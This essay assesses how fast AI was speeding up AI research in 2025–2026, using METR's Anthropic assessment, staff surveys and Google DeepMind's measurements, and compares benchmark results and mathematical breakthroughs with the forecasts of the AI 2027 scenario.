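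In a later METR trial, by contrast, developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR thought this was too low because people who found AI very useful were less willing to join a trial that required them to do some tasks without it. Such trials become harder to run as AI improves, because fewer suitable developers will agree to take part.

Surveys are easier to run and give much higher numbers. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much AI sped up their coding, and the median answer was 2x in the survey the AI Futures Project cited. Answers about Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% to a 700% speed-up. In April 2026 the average was 4x, up from 1.25x seven months earlier.

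There are good reasons to distrust the self-reported level. The developers in the first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions lacked detail, and their framing may have affected the answers. The rise is harder to dismiss, since a constant tendency to exaggerate would not make the answers triple in seven months.

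Forecasts depend heavily on how much one trusts the staff's estimates. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the excess speed-up, which is the speed-up minus one, so that no help from AI counts as zero. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current speed-up of 2 times, an excess that doubles every five months, and a required speed-up of 20 times for an automated coder. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. If the staff's April estimate of 4 times is right and the excess doubles every three and a half months, it has to grow only from 3 to 19, which takes about nine months and gives a date in early 2027.

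### From faster coding to faster research

Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor than it speeds up coding. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that part four times faster, the whole week's work goes 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding could at most double the pace, because the researcher would still need judgment to choose experiments and computing power to run them.

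Commenters on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR about the growth in code output at Anthropic considered the same limit. If the other half of the work were a strict bottleneck, useful code could at most double, so a larger rise means people are using code differently. One commenter's team now tests more product ideas because testing takes little effort, but finds good ones about as often as before.

In their February grading, the AI Futures Project's writers accepted that AI was helping a lot with coding and less with other parts of AI research, and said they had never predicted it would be great at every part of that research. That is true, but AI 2027 describes Agent-1 as "great at helping with AI research", and readers could reasonably have expected more than a great coder. The scenario predicted a progress multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 1.9 by the end of the year. At the time of the grading,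 the team thought the real figure was well behind.

### Anthropic's models improve twice as fast

Nine months later, the estimate was very different. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, at least on well-specified tasks. For the assessment, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewed unpublished data and interviewed about 15 employees.

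The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one number so that people can compare models from different years. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the index for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

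Other reasonable choices of analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump in early 2026 with no change in the underlying rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to support.

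Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders cannot check that evidence, so they have to rely largely on METR's judgment that the acceleration came from AI. The finding still deserves more weight than a company's own figures, because METR took no payment and could disclose that evidence had been redacted.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attributed about 80% of the extra 0.9 above the normal rate to AI, which gives an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times. They judged this to be five months ahead of their AI 2027 forecast. A rougher conversion also puts Anthropic ahead. The scenario credits algorithms with half of AI progress, so an overall pace of 1.7 needs a progress multiplier of about 2.4. OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 2 to 3 in January 2027.

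The most aggressive version of the team's model, from August, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Everyone on the team now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. METR's report was the biggest reason, so the forecast shares its uncertainty, including the possibility that a test index overstates how fast AI is improving at messier work.

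Anthropic had said in its filing for a share offering that it might soon meet its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

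### Google finds no speed-up, then credits one

Google DeepMind's own measurements from October 2026 showed no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of model abilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

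Google's result is expected given the bottlenecks in research, and it shows that the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of research speed. It does not refute METR's finding, because the companies use AI differently and measure progress with different indexes. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all companies' models would also make sense if Anthropic had sped up much more than its rivals.

Google's position then shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, and executives have commercial reasons to describe their AI this way. Still, at the pace METR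 described, the October figures could have been out of date six weeks later.

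## How uneven AI ability was, compared with the scenario

AI 2027 describes AI as better at some things than others, which many writers call jaggedness. An AI that wins olympiad medals but makes mistakes when booking travel is therefore consistent with the scenario. The mathematics results would count against it only if AI's strengths and weaknesses formed a different pattern from the one it described. AI ability can differ between fields, between short and long tasks, and between parts of the work in a single field, and the scenario made a separate assumption about each.

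### What the scenario assumed

Between fields, AI 2027 expected AI to be good at most things and to excel at AI research, the skill that OpenBrain trains hardest.

The scenario expected a much larger gap between AI's ability on short tasks and on long ones. Agent-1, for example, has trouble with unfamiliar video games. In January 2027, OpenBrain tries to close this gap in its next model, Agent-2, by paying people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks and by training the model on video games, coding challenges and research tasks.

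AI 2027 separates engineering from research taste within AI research. In the scenario, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its judgment about which experiments are worth running only equals that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile.

### Actual gains against forecast gains

One rough way to compare fields in 2025 is to divide the actual rise in the best score on each test by the rise that the median forecaster expected in AI Digest's survey of 421 forecasters. On Cybench, the hacking test, the best score was 35% at the time of the forecasts. The median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%, so the actual gain of 47 points was 174% of the expected 27.

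| Test | Expected gain | Actual gain | Actual as a share of expected | Same, from the score before o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 16.3 points | 9.2 points | 56% | 78% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 16 points | 16.7 points | 104% | 102% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 106% | 106% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 35.5 points | 48.1 points | 135% | – |
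| Cybench (hacking) | 27 points | 47 points | 174% | – |

Progress was clearly uneven relative to these expectations. Mathematics was in the middle of the table, almost level with machine-learning engineering. The largest difference was between two kinds of coding work, software repair and hacking.

However, these ratios are sensitive to the starting scores. Only three of the tests have a starting score that includes o3. The survey's reference scores also changed several weeks after its release, so some people forecast software repair from 55% and others from 72%. The software repair ratio is either 56% or 78%, depending on which starting score is used.

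Benchmark ceilings also limit how much a score can rise. Because of faulty problems, a model starting at 72% on SWE-bench Verified had only about 20 points left to gain. Epoch AI calculated that RE-Bench has a theoretical maximum of about 1.82, which some forecasts exceeded. One way to allow for ceilings is to measure gains in log-odds, which gives more weight to a move from 80% to 90% than to one from 50% to 60%. On that scale, the ratio is 48% for software repair and 193% for hacking, so the order stays the same.

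FrontierMath's faulty problems could change the table's order. Epoch AI's audit left 57% of the main set unchanged. If AI could never score on the other problems, counting only the sound ones would raise the starting score from 24% to 42% and the final score from 40.7% to 71%. AI would then have gained 29 points where forecasters expected 16, a ratio of about 180%, the highest in the table. This is an extreme case, partly because forecasters would presumably have predicted a larger rise from the corrected starting score.

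The ratios also measure the forecasters' mistakes as well as AI's abilities, most obviously on hacking.

### One general ability or many

Epoch AI also studied unevenness without using forecasts, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between models. If skills were unrelated, no single sum would account for much, but one sum accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar for science questions, programming, contest mathematics and FrontierMath, so a model good at one was usually good at the rest.

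A second weighted sum of test scores was just large enough to stand out from what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as OSWorld, and negative weights to tests of vision and to FrontierMath's Tier 4. A colleague who saw the weights recognised them as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models that scored highest on this sum were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

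The single dominant factor has two possible explanations. Models may have one underlying ability, so that anything a company does to raise it improves every skill. Or the skills may be separate, and companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same in either case. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for separate skills, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. This fits AI 2027's emphasis on OpenBrain's deliberate focus.

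The pattern was still there in spring 2026, though weaker. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's results in the two fields with its general level. In most generations, Claude models did better than their general level at software engineering. They had done worse than it in mathematics, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of it.

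Epoch AI compared how different tests rank the same models. The median correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Some of this agreement arises simply because almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025.

None of these statistics measures how large the gaps between fields are. Suppose three successive models score 20%, 30% and 40% on a laboratory test and 20%, 50% and 80% on a mathematics test. Both tests rank the models in the same order, and a single factor explains every score, yet the gap between the fields grows from 0 to 40 points. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software can't show such a gap either. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the method puts every field on the same scale as the general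 index, so the indices don't show whether two fields improved at the same rate.

### Where ability was more even than it looked

The best argument that AI became less uneven in 2025 is that general models replaced specialised ones. AlphaProof could only prove formal statements, but a year later versions of Gemini did very well at both the mathematical Olympiad and the university programming finals. Gemini 3 Pro then had the best recorded score on RE-Bench and, for a few weeks, a leading score on FrontierMath. If mathematics had needed specialised AI, as Go once did, a strong result in mathematics would have meant little for coding.

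AI models also did well on written physics problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts regrade models' answers on six physics tests and found faults in all six. Mistakes in the tests accounted for 63% of the supposed errors that the experts audited. On the corrected problems, GPT-5.6-Sol solved more than 90% within four attempts in every test, and its average on single attempts was close to 90% in all but one.

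These audits suggest that some of the apparent unevenness in AI ability came from differences in test quality. FrontierMath had a much larger share of faulty problems than SWE-bench Verified seems to have, so the difference between a model's scores on the two also reflects how carefully people wrote and checked the problems.

AI models' knowledge of biology advanced faster than the survey's forecasters expected. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that it would raise this rating from medium to high during 2025, and it did. AI 2027 had predicted that Agent-1 could substantially help someone make such a weapon. But mid-2025 models did not significantly affect whether novices could complete basic work in a real biology laboratory, so the advance was mostly in the models' written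 answers.

### Mistakes on easy questions

There is also good evidence that AI ability was very uneven, and not only between mathematics and laboratory science. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

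The Google team wrote the questions in groups of four close variants. Each question had to be simple, need no expert knowledge and make an AI's failure look absurd. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam's results therefore overstate how often AI fails at easy questions in general.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one correct answer in four tries was enough, they all reached 100%. When they had to answer every variant of a question correctly on every try, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between these two standards ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

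Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. This helps explain why the same generation of AI could prove hard theorems but miscount mugs, since the methods that raised mathematical ability depend heavily on longer reasoning.

Small error rates compound in automated work. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 5% of the time, if its errors were independent and nobody corrected them. AI 2027 predicted unreliable agents that bungle everyday tasks, but attributed this mainly to their weakness at long tasks. Kelly and colleagues found unreliability on single questions, which involve no long plan.

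### Uneven ability within mathematics

In an interview with Epoch AI, recorded around the time it introduced its Open Problems collection, Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt said that models' ability varied widely between branches of mathematics. He said they were better than he was at proving certain inequalities and seemed strong at optimisation, but were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory.

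Litt thought the differences came partly from training data. Inequalities probably had more of it, and he believed that optimisation experts at OpenAI had produced a lot for their own field. The ability to write code also helped more in some branches than in others. A program can search for numbers that violate an inequality, but for many conjectures in geometry there is no useful program to write.

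The models also seemed to work differently in the branches of mathematics where they were weaker. In algebraic geometry, they mostly looked in published papers for something close to the given statement and added a step or two, whereas they made a real attempt at questions in combinatorics. Litt thought a graduate student who knew as much algebraic geometry as the models would have reasoned much further.

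Litt warned against concluding much from any particular weakness, since human mathematicians are also good at some problems and bad at others. Only three or four models could do mathematics reasonably well at the time, and they tended to solve the same problems. Thousands of mathematicians who think in different ways can together solve a much wider range of problems.

He was right to be cautious, because AI's weakness in number theory did not last. By the end of November 2026, AI had used algebraic number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture and had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Litt had given roughly a 15% chance that known approaches would lead to a proof of the hypothesis within ten years. He also predicted that AI would solve no Millennium Prize problem by itself in that time, but OpenAI's model produced its Navier–Stokes proof within a year.

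Another gap remained between answering existing questions and coming up with new ideas. Litt said he would be impressed by an AI that made an interesting new definition, posed a good conjecture or built a theory. The famous results of 2026 all answered questions that people had already asked, some of them more than a century earlier. AI 2027 predicted a similar split within AI research, where Agent-2 is much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them.

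### Unfamiliar games and long projects

AI 2027's remark about video games held up well. In July 2026, several months after Agent-1's fictional release, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether an AI gets better at a hard task with repeated attempts. The first results suggested that AI struggled to learn from these attempts. In November, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still described the ability to master an unfamiliar video game quickly as one of the main differences between people and AI. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the online games shop, by the end of 2027, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

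Litt saw the same weakness in mathematics. People develop an intuition for a new mathematical object by playing with it and working out examples for months. His example was a new kind of space that the mathematician Peter Scholze was developing. A model could read Scholze's paper but could not become familiar with the space the way a person does unless its developer trained a new model.

Litt thought the main obstacle to automating research, in mathematics as elsewhere, was that AI could not do a task that takes a person six months. He expected AI to produce good research mathematics at about the time it could manage software projects of that length. But according to Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, on which people had worked for decades. AI that is bad at long tasks can still solve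 problems that take people a very long time if it finds a short route that they missed.

### Scenarios that put mathematics first

Other forecasters had expected mathematics to stand out. In February 2025, two months before AI 2027, the blogger L Rudolf L published *A History of the Future*, a scenario in which mathematics changes as much in two years as programming did in about four. In the scenario, AI easily wins gold at the Olympiad, and by 2026 Google DeepMind has solved a Millennium Prize problem almost entirely with AI. He reasoned that proofs are easy to check, so poor training data does not hold AI back.

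Rudolf L's forecast was close. He named the wrong company for the Millennium Prize problem and expected a solution built on techniques specific to one area of mathematics, but both milestones were reached when he predicted. He also expected scientists to hand over the mathematical part of almost any project to AI by 2027, and the corrected physics scores make that look plausible for well-defined problems.

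In Rudolf L's scenario, though, the mathematical breakthrough has little immediate effect beyond making mathematics doctoral students anxious about their future. This is consistent with the AI 2027 team's decision to concentrate on coding. Rudolf L was predicting which skills would improve fastest, while the AI 2027 team cared mostly about which would change the course of AI development. His scenario was more useful for anticipating AI's mathematical ability in 2025, and theirs for forecasting AI research.

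*The Rising Sea*, another early scenario, has a fictional DeepMind model called ProofZero win gold in mid-2025, and a DeepMind model did win gold then. But the scenario assumed that in late 2025 companies could train reasoning only in mathematics and "a little bit on coding", which made AI ability more uneven than it turned out to be. Coding agents improved greatly that year, and the models that reached gold wrote ordinary prose, not the formal proofs that the scenario's account of training relies on.

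### Does strength in mathematics carry over to AI research?

Patel changed his forecast in November 2026 largely because of mathematics. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

Patel accepted that AI had done best on the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check, such as finding counterexamples. He quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who saw "very little evidence" that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a theorem partly for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company mainly wants cheaper training or smarter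 models and can use a method that nobody fully understands.

AI's persistence in combining known ideas from neighbouring fields should therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. One of Patel's examples is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was published in 2017. Many researchers already knew about attention, its main ingredient, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

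Critics doubted that AI research is as easy to check as mathematics. Cindy Wu objected that someone must first decide what to measure, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it learns a new game. He added that methods developed on narrow measures often work on other tasks too. For example, researchers built the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code.

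Patel called GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. He expects even such a model to discover better training methods, which would then produce models with broader skills. The same happens in AI 2027, so on this point Patel was coming to share the scenario's view that unevenness is temporary.

AI research ideas can cost much more to test than mathematical results, which is a serious difficulty for the comparison. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, studied whether better data or better model designs explained progress since 2019, and Patel guessed that the computing cost up to about $100,000. Each result in OpenAI's October mathematics release probably cost $1,000 or less. A company can't test AI research ideas nearly as freely, so it needs good judgment about which ones to try. The mathematics results provide little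 evidence of that judgment, since people had already chosen the problems.

The study's findings were more favourable to Patel. Data explained more of the progress than model design did, and the main improvements came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, and a computer can measure the results of much of it.

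Kokotajlo, like Patel, expects that once AI becomes good at research, it will make faster progress with the same computing power and data, and so improve itself many times over. Erdil mainly doubts this, because he thinks there is too little evidence that it would continue for long. He gave it a 10 to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, against Kokotajlo's more than 50%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. If computing power is the main limit, even an AI that is brilliant at well-defined problems would have to wait for its experiments to run.

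Comparing individual companies gives some reason to doubt that mathematics is the best leading indicator. METR measured its clearest speed-up of AI progress at Anthropic, whose Claude models had been stronger at software than at mathematics for several generations. Google's models reached gold at the 2025 Olympiad, but in October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up. The comparison covers only two companies, which measured progress in different ways, and Claude had nearly closed its gap in mathematics by spring 2026. Still, it suggests that software skill did more than mathematical skill to speed up AI research at first, as AI 2027's emphasis on coding would imply.
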